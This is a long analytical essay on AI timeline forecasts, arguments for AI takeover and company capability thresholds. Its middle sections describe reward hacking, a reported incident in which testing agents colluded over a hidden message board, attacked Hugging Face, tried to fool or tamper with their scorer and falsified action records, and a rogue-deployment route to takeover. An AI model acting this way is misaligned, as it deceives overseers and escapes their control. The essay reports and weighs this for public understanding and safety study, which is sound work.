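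The AI Futures Project built a model to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's coders, and how long it will then take to reach fully automated research and superintelligence. A trend line alone doesn't show how long the horizon must be before AI can replace the coders, or what happens afterwards.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the main inputs to the forecast include the present time horizon, the horizon that an automated coder needs, the growth in computing power and research staff, how much AI speeds up research, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The newer version measures progress against "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. He says calendar time would be a poor guide because investment and hiring cannot keep growing at their present pace for many years, while AI might make research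 faster.

The most disputed input is the shape of the curve. AI's time horizon could grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long, or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Lifland expects superexponential growth because he thinks AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which an exponential curve never reaches. He also thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skills for a 500-year task, whereas going from one-minute tasks to five-minute ones takes many new skills.

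The original model of April 2025 gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to something slower. In the newer model, Lifland puts about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide range for how strong the effect is.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which attacked this part of the original version. There, each superexponential doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first takes *T* months, infinitely many take

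*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*.

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so an AI that can barely do a one-second task reaches an infinite horizon on the same day as one that can do a week's work. The forecast date therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. titotal also argued that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted past data badly, and that a graph the project had circulated did not match its model.

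It is hard to tell from the data which curve is right, because the two differ little at first. The superexponential curve rises from 16 hours to a working month in 12 months, and the exponential curve does so in 13.5. That six-week difference is far smaller than METR's margins of error. After 40 months, however, the superexponential curve is infinite, while the exponential curve has reached about eight years of full-time work.

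Lifland, replying for the authors in 2025, accepted several of titotal's corrections and revised the model, but he defended superexponential growth and still considered the forecast useful. In the AXRP interview, he conceded that his belief in the curve depended little on past data, and that he set its strength partly from his own sense of how much harder one task length is than another. He also said people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder must be.

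Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but the dates depend on it steepening within two or three years, and the argument supports that only weakly. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him why the curve should go to infinity in 2027 and not in 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

The group's published dates have moved a long way in both directions.

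| When | Automated coding or research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, dates in *AI 2027* | Coding in early 2027 | By early 2028 |
| January 2026, revised forecast | Coding in the early 2030s | 2034 |
| November 2026, Kokotajlo's view | All AI research, slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Expected in 2027 |

The April dates were not the whole team's medians, since Lifland's median for general AI was then about 2031. The January dates come from HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which relays an article in the Guardian. At the time, Kokotajlo said events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the dates moved earlier again.

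Mowshowitz thinks many forecasters overreacted to METR's report, partly to make up for having ignored what the companies had been saying for months. He thinks the chance of fully automated research in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Surveys of larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of AI experts as well as superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it later.

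| Source | Who and when | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI | Expert panel and superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2,778 researchers, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, without help | 50% by 2047 |
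| AI Impacts | The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus | About 1,800 forecasters, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |

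FRI's dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100. The experts' median chance of that was 80%. If it does arrive before 2100, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%.

The two AI Impacts results show how much a question's wording can affect a forecast. The question about occupations produced a date 69 years later than the question about tasks, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The respondents can't have had a firm view of the date. Metaculus's questions have precise tests, but an AI could pass the easier set without being able to run a laboratory, and the harder set could remain unpassed long after AI has automated research because robots lack the necessary dexterity.

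### How earlier forecasts fared

Survey respondents have mostly underestimated AI progress. In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. FRI has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

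In 2022, respondents to AI Impacts' survey predicted that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so within a year or two. The survey's forecast for when machines will outdo people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in the 2023 edition. In a 2025 review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Todd found that Metaculus's average forecast for general AI had moved even further, dropping from 50 years away to five years away over a four-year period.

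Specialists have made the same mistake over shorter periods. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the next month, and in March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra, with a time horizon of about a working week (40 hours), seems to have reached the top of her range months before the end of the year, though on a revised set of tasks.

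Kokotajlo's record is better. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Alexander, who was working with Kokotajlo when he assessed the forecast on Astral Codex Ten, judged it largely right, apart from some wrong dates and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Kokotajlo's group has also overestimated the pace of progress, since measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

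These results are a good reason to make the surveys' dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Most of the failed predictions concerned tests that a computer or an examiner can mark, and AI has improved fastest on such tests. The demanding definitions of general AI also include work that has no agreed right answer.

### The disagreement of November 2026

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, Christiano said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI systems much better than people at almost everything) within a year if development did not slow down. He gave a takeover a lower probability. He had joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, notes that Christiano stressed how uncertain the timing is.

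The forecast is striking because Christiano was long the best-known defender of a slow takeoff. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, takeoff would be fast by his own test.

Eleven days later, Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel gives Erdil's figure as about 20%, but Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

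These figures are easier to compare as yearly rates. A one-in-three chance each year adds up to about 57% by the end of 2028, so Christiano's forecast would be close to Kokotajlo's if it held for a second year. Erdil's 20% over the same period is about 10% a year. The 2040 date is for a different event, full automation, so it isn't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's 2027.

Erdil attributes the gap mainly to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which the research loop keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Software would improve by many orders of magnitude before the loop ended, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to consider this likely, while Kokotajlo thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once AI does all the research.

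They also disagree about AI's present weaknesses. Today's systems need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Kokotajlo expects such limits to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerates. If he is wrong, AI could become superb at coding and still need years of real-world data to learn other work.

If the software loop dies out early, progress will again depend on chips, data and staff, and companies can't multiply their spending on these indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons* similarly argues that general AI will either arrive during the current surge of investment or, once that slows, may take many more years. Forecasts built this way have two peaks, one in the next few years and one much later. A fairly small change in the odds of a software-only singularity can then move the median date by a decade, from one peak to the other. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that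 their probabilities were not very far apart, and that 20% was already high enough for governments to need a plan.

The shortest forecasts remain a minority view even among people who worry about AI taking over, most of whom expect the extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article also describes a small community with close personal ties. Christiano and Cotra, for example, are married. Several of its members changed their forecasts after reading the same METR report, from which Anthropic had removed much of the evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among forecasters who had worked independently. But the surveys with later dates were all taken before the report appeared, and their respondents have underestimated the pace of AI progress before.

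### If the date passes quietly

Mowshowitz argues that if superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, the forecasters should lose some credibility, but only about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016, after he had given Donald Trump a real chance. Many people will say in that case that the forecasters have been refuted.

Suppose someone gives equal credence to a fast view, with a one-in-three chance of superintelligence each year, and a slow view, with a one-in-ten chance. A year without superintelligence has a probability of 67% on the fast view and 90% on the slow one. After one such year, credence in the fast view should fall from 50% to about 43%, and after three it should be about 29%. If governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down, credence in the fast view should hardly fall at all, because Christiano's figure assumes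 that they don't.

Most of the staged path could also hold if the thresholds were crossed late, because none of its six assumptions specifies a year. A delay would give people longer to prepare, and it might make the small-steps assumption more plausible. But forecasters could keep postponing the date indefinitely, so they need to be judged on predictions that can be proved wrong sooner. Erdil has offered two for 2027: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at about human speed. For Kokotajlo, the most important test is whether progress accelerates once AI does all the research. If a company fully automated its research and its models improved no faster, his account of the intelligence explosion would be wrong, even if the automation had arrived when he predicted.

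## How AI systems could come to overpower human control

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year concerns only what AI will be able to do. For people to lose control by the active route, AI systems would also have to act against human oversight, and people would have to fail to stop them. In the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano explained how he thinks this could happen. The AI pioneer and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosted the talks, and Christiano and Wiblin later released them as a podcast.

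Christiano defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people might well die, but a world in which everyone survived and people had no say in what happened would also count as a takeover.

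The argument has five links:

1. Developers train AI systems to get high scores.
2. The systems come to seek high scores, or something else that nobody intended.
3. People become an obstacle to those goals.
4. Capable systems gain access, copies of themselves and resources.
5. Attempts to shut them down stop working.

The evidence gets thinner along the chain. Researchers have observed the first link and part of the second, while the last is conjecture.

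### From high scores to unintended goals

In reinforcement learning, developers give a model tasks, score its attempts and adjust it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The first step in the argument, which nobody seriously disputes, is that companies train agents this way "to get as much reward as they can", as Christiano writes in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (September 2026).

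The score only stands in for what the developer wants. If a coding agent's score depends on passing a set of tests, the agent can raise it by fixing the program or by altering the tests. Researchers call the second method reward hacking. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that in the typical public case of early 2026, a single agent edited its tests or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see.

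Developers can penalise cheating, but as in Christiano's example of the altered records, that may only teach a system to cheat more cleverly. Suppose an agent has a task it can't do honestly. An honest failure earns nothing, an undetected cheat earns one point, and a detected cheat loses one. If the checker catches 40% of clumsy cheats, clumsy cheating earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so training encourages it. Raising the penalty to two points lowers the average to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so training discourages it. But a careful cheat that the checker catches only 10% of the time still earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. The heavier penalty removes the cheating that people were most likely to see, but it would remove all cheating only if the agent never came across the careful method.

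The second link includes a claim about goals, which is inferred from the behaviour described so far. A system that alters its tests may have learned a trick that works on coding tasks, or it may seek high scores in any situation and by any method. The two look the same in training. They would differ in a new situation where the trick is useless, because a system with the broader goal would invent another way to get a high score.

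### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents faced a new situation of this kind when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks. Each task gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow what the task required, which the test's designers hadn't realised.

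According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, then discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their tasks.

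Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had got each answer, so they organised several large projects to fool the scorer or tamper with it. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects, and that its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. Many people had first assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up a check on how the agents got their answers, so they could have submitted them and passed.

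The agents were well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the others. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. These were meant to deceive the automated scorer, but people would have relied on the same records.

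Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. At least one refused after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They also did not examine how agents later compromised OpenAI's own systems. This omission matters for Christiano's argument because he says the agents ended up in control of the computers that ran their evaluation.

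The incident considerably strengthens the second link. The agents formed a theory about how someone would judge them and spent days working on it together, rather than repeating a familiar trick. It is still unclear how they came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

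### When people become the obstacle

Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to Wiblin's summary of the lectures, the main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

The usual argument for the first of these is that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources, keep running and avoid interference. Uuk and colleagues call this the instrumental convergence thesis. A system that seeks a high score has reason to tamper with whatever sets the score, which in July was a program. The same reasoning applies to a person who can overrule the program, retrain the system or switch it off. Nobody has shown that this reasoning leads a real system to attack its overseers on its own initiative, so the third link remains an inference.

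The inference also depends on how far ahead the system's goals reach. An agent that cares only about its score on a three-day task would gain little from controlling a government. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), finds Christiano's argument sound but lists several ways the outcome could be better. An AI system might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or hold back because the plan was too risky. People might also notice the danger in time to stop it.

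In July, activity on the message board fell sharply once many agents' runs had ended, but some projects continued because later agents took them over. Short-lived goals are therefore less reassuring when agents can pass projects on.

Cotra writes that, in her personal view, compared with the reward hacking of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they concealed. The figure conveys her alarm but isn't a measurement, and it assumes that reward hacking leads to takeover, which is the point in dispute.

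One reader of Cotra's essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and that communication and concealment helped. Christiano could accept this, since his argument doesn't require AI systems to hate people or love power. He and the reader would disagree only about whether a stronger system that tried equally hard would target only the scorer.

### From a foothold to control

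Cotra also describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation, which she calls a rogue deployment, on the company's computers. They would bring newer and more capable models into it and weaken the company's systems for detecting intruders. As the company handed more work to AI, the hidden operation would gain control of how the company built its next models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those models, and the agents could use that dependence to seize power.

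She wrote at the end of August 2026 that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. Some readers thought she meant that a takeover would happen by then, and she added an explanation.

Parts of this fourth link have already occurred on a small scale. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, and hundreds of them worked as a group. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano also cited a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Claude tried to put malicious code into open-source software. We can reasonably infer that more capable agents would gain more access, but it is conjecture that they could keep a large operation secret for months while security staff, rival companies and other AI systems were looking for one. The agents in July hardly tried to hide from people, so their actions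 didn't test this.

Christiano expects AI to have large advantages in a conflict with humans. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said in the second lecture that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. The advantages he listed were hacking, political manipulation, new weapons, and control of robots and infrastructure. The evidence is strongest for hacking, which AI systems already do well, and weakest for control of the physical world, because robots are still scarce and clumsy compared with software.

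AI systems might be able to take control without defeating everyone. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that AI systems could offer technology and other benefits to countries that cooperated with them. People would then be on both sides of the conflict, and the systems could rely on their human allies for physical work.

### Why switching AI off might fail

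Christiano gives several reasons why cutting the power before any of this happens may be harder than it sounds. A company or country that stops using AI puts itself at risk if its rivals carry on. Shutting AI down everywhere would require many people to agree, and the AI systems could interfere with their attempts to coordinate. In his interview with Patel, he also warned that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. The danger would then remain even if the company switched off its own copy.

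A shutdown also does more damage the later it happens. Suppose a company suspects that agents have compromised its computers. In the first week, it can erase everything and restore a copy from the previous month, which loses some work and embarrasses the managers. Two years later, AI has rewritten the company's software, trained its newest models and taken over its security. The last copy that anyone trusts is too old to run the business, and the staff who understood it have left. The managers could still turn everything off, but doing so might bankrupt the company, and they would need strong evidence to convince the board.

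This fifth link is conjecture, because no AI system has yet resisted a determined effort by people to remove it. OpenAI contained its agents in July and later paused some of its training, which shows that people can stop present systems inside one company. It doesn't show whether they could stop systems that had spread to many countries and that people depended on, which is the situation all of Christiano's reasons concern.

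### How likely Christiano thinks a takeover is

Christiano has given several estimates, which differ mainly because they assume different things.

| When in 2026 | Period | What he assumes | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | One year | Everything considered | 4% |
| September | Three years | Everything considered | 15% |
| November, first lecture | Not stated | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About even |
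| November, interview | One year | The present situation | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November, interview | One year | Developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them much | Significantly more than 10% |

The September figures were for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which is close to his definition of takeover. He offers all these numbers as subjective judgements. In the first lecture he said there is no quantitative model for such an event and no set of similar events to count.

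News reports often gave the even odds without the condition. Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect the industry to take the fastest and easiest path. He still calls the risk "exceptionally high", assuming realistic government responses.

His estimate for the coming year may not have risen much between September and November. The September figure of 4% was arguably already nearer 10% than 1%, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. But he had become more worried about the speed of AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he said the data deserved little confidence.

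If there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at full speed, and about an even chance of losing control of it once it exists, the risk for the year is about 17%. This fits fairly well with "significantly more than 10%". Both inputs are his own, so the agreement shows only that his beliefs are consistent.

Christiano sits on the OpenAI board's safety committee, so he has ties to the industry he criticises. According to Infobae, Gizmodo pointed out that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them, but thought it cynical to leave the matter there. Christiano runs one such organisation, the Alignment Research Center. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts its chance of success nearer 10% than 50%, which is some evidence that he isn't motivated by fundraising, since such a low estimate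 could put donors off.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, objects to such numbers altogether. According to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika, he complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of human extinction rests on no research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang is right that these numbers are opinions, but people can still sensibly act on them, as Hinton's reply implies. The bus comparison only works if the risk is somewhere near 10%, though, because people board vehicles every day despite a very small chance of a crash.

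### What the experiments support

The argument can be judged more systematically by the quality of the experiments behind it. In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of 19 studies, covering eight properties that an AI system might need in order to escape control. For each study, three of the reviewers independently judged whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment. A serious failure on any of these criteria made the evidence "speculative". Milder problems made it "weakly plausible" if the study found the property and "weakly implausible" if it did not.

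| Property | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | The broadest evidence, but often from artificial prompts |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and pursuing the wrong goal in new settings | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
| Copying itself to other computers without help | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
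| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible | The best study found against it, and models may only have memorised the answers |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. No study did well on the question of whether its results would hold in real use.

The rating could hardly have been much higher. Uuk and colleagues observe that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly, because nobody should let an AI system try to take over a real power grid. A dangerous system and a harmless one might therefore both produce "weakly plausible" evidence for years. The reviewers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, but they still found nothing conclusive.

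The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the agents that attacked Hugging Face. That attack supplies some of the realism the earlier experiments lacked, because the company was real and nobody had designed the test to tempt the agents into deceiving anyone. The agents' behavior is also evidence against the low rating for awareness of one's own situation. They read a paper about their own test and reasoned at length about how the test's scorer would judge them. They got an important detail wrong, but trying to work this out required some grasp of their situation.

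### Objections

**The incident came from a strange test and weak containment.** OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, had given many of them impossible tasks, and had failed to keep them apart. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why the company hadn't run the test on fully disconnected computers. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves on ordinary tasks, such as booking a hotel.

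Still, impossible tasks are common outside tests. An employee may ask an agent for a sales report when the data no longer exist, and the agent will often be able to fake one. Better containment would have helped, but agents are useful largely because they are connected to other systems, and companies are connecting them to more. The failure also happened at OpenAI, a leading AI company, during a test of dangerous abilities, when one would expect staff to be on guard. The objection is a reason to expect such behaviour less often, but it does little to show that ordinary users will contain agents better than OpenAI did.

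Others say that the systems merely follow instructions and that critics are reading human qualities into them, Ajker Patrika reports. Hinton partly agrees. He says the agents that wrote "oh my God" on finding the message board were copying a human phrase and didn't mean it. But the attack on Hugging Face did not depend on what the agents felt, and no one had instructed them to carry it out. "Following instructions" can therefore only mean pursuing the task far beyond what the instructions allowed, which is what worries Christiano.

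**Present models mostly behave well.** This point came up in the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, and everyday experience supports it. Even in July, only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents used the message board. That low share is less reassuring given that most of the others may never have found the board or been given an impossible task. By the afternoon of 11 July, the great majority of the agents then using the board had joined the attack. Good behaviour seems to have depended on circumstances, and average behaviour on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how models will behave on rare ones.

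Yudkowsky's point about concealment applies here too, since good behaviour under supervision doesn't show what a system would do once nobody could stop it. But the argument must stay open to refutation, so good behaviour can't always be dismissed as cunning. If models kept behaving well when they wrongly believed that nobody could catch them, that would be real evidence against the second link.

**Intelligence does not by itself confer power**, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology*. This counts against any account in which an AI system overpowers humans through intelligence alone. According to Antena 3, Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the AI industry, has said that AI could worsen serious threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but that he sees no credible way for humanity to die out in the near term.

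Cotra's account doesn't depend on such a leap, because people give the AI systems most of their power. The company provides the computers and hands its work over to the systems, and governments come to rely on the result. Access controls could interrupt this process at several points, so the objection is a good argument for keeping them strict. It is weaker as a prediction, since agents have already exceeded their access. Marcus's point is also compatible with Christiano's definition, under which a takeover could leave everyone alive.

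**Many AI systems with different owners could keep one another in check if they acted independently.** A bank's AI would detect an attack by someone else's, and rival companies would have reason to expose each other's failures. If ten independent monitors each had a 20% chance of reporting a plot, the chance of at least one report would be 89%. Shulman doubts that the systems would be independent. He argues that if similar training gave them all an interest in a takeover, they could all act at once, leaving none to stop the others. If the ten monitors always acted alike, the chance of a report would stay at 20%.

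The July incident gives some support to both sides. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart cooperated readily, but they all came from one company and shared an interest in a cheat that would work for all of them. Systems with different owners and tasks would have less in common. One agent also refused, which shows that agents don't always go along with the group. The protection that variety gives will depend on how different the systems really are, and companies reduce it when they copy one another's training methods.

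**Language models may never reach human-level intelligence.** Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton in 2018, does not think large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots and agents, are a workable route to it. He has long argued that a system learns too little about the physical world and planning from predicting text. If he is right, the fourth and fifth links could fail because the systems lack the ability, whatever their goals.

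Christiano responds by pointing to recent progress. In the second lecture, he said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years. Infobae reports that he gave the example of a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. A year earlier, AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, and now they do about 40%. Such a steep rise is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are near their limit, although freelance jobs done on a computer don't test what LeCun thinks is missing.

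Developers could also add what language models lack, or replace them with something better. LeCun's own research aims at machines that understand the physical world, so he objects to one method and the dates people derive from it. If another method worked, developers would still have to decide what to reward the system for.

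## Whether warning signs and limits could stop the process in time

If AI gets harder to shut down the longer people depend on it, people need to decide in advance when to stop. The leading AI companies have tried to do this with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or halt. If these promises worked, they would cast doubt on the staged path's assumptions that rivalry keeps developers from stopping and that progress in aligning AI lags behind progress in its abilities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had models at or near such a threshold, so their conduct can now be compared with their promises.

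### How a capability threshold works

A company first describes a dangerous ability, then tests each new model for it. If a model has the ability, the company must put safeguards in place before releasing it or, at higher levels, before training it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, because it could do harm from inside the company. OpenAI runs automated tests, with pass marks set in advance, on models that might be near a threshold. A group of OpenAI's leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, studies the results, can order deeper checks by experts, and recommends what to do. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

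So the people who would lose most from a halt also decide whether the company has to call one. European Union law requires leading developers to have such a policy, but OpenAI's commitments under it are voluntary.

### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

| Threshold | What AI must be able to do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Tighten security |
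| OpenAI, Critical | Outdo people as a research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or plausibly cause much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely | Complete security, monitoring and alignment projects, and publish a risk report that outsiders review |

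The Anthropic row comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. In its example, AI normally improves ninefold in a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. Because the gains multiply, two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold improvement. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to achieve that.

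OpenAI's Critical threshold, a fivefold speed-up, is much further away. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, which puts Anthropic at about its own threshold but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI's test is also slow to trigger, because the speed-up must last "several months". OpenAI's example is a new generation every four weeks, so if "several months" means three, the company would build about three more generations before it had to halt.

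The other test for the Critical level, a superhuman research scientist, should give earlier warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that this test would also come too late and that nobody can measure it properly. It proposes that companies halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. The horizon reported in November 2026 was about a working week, so reaching two months would take three doublings, or about 11 months at the recent pace.

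A numerical limit is harder to dispute than the word "superhuman", but METR's margin of error for a single model has been wide enough to shift the date of a halt based on such a limit by more than a year.

The two companies also promise different things. OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has "specified" safeguards. That probably means more than writing them down, because elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, remain more cautious than the rival, and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

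Anthropic has no duty to halt at its threshold. Until February 2026 it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did, and to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. In its new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Under those measures, a developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that training has not given them dangerous goals.

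In April, Anthropic added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Outsiders can't use that sentence to hold the company to a pause, because it doesn't commit the company to pausing.

### How companies have judged their own models

Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

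METR reviewed the case Anthropic made in its risk report that month. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly because nobody had reported the model automating research in any important field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

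The next risk report, in August, covered February to July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. It raised the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that nobody at the company noticed for 11 months. A company can therefore identify a danger correctly, add the safeguard its thresholds require, and still be unprotected.

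Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review of the company's risk reports, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that it had not done so. METR did review the section on automated research, and in November it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though those models might have crossed the early-warning threshold.

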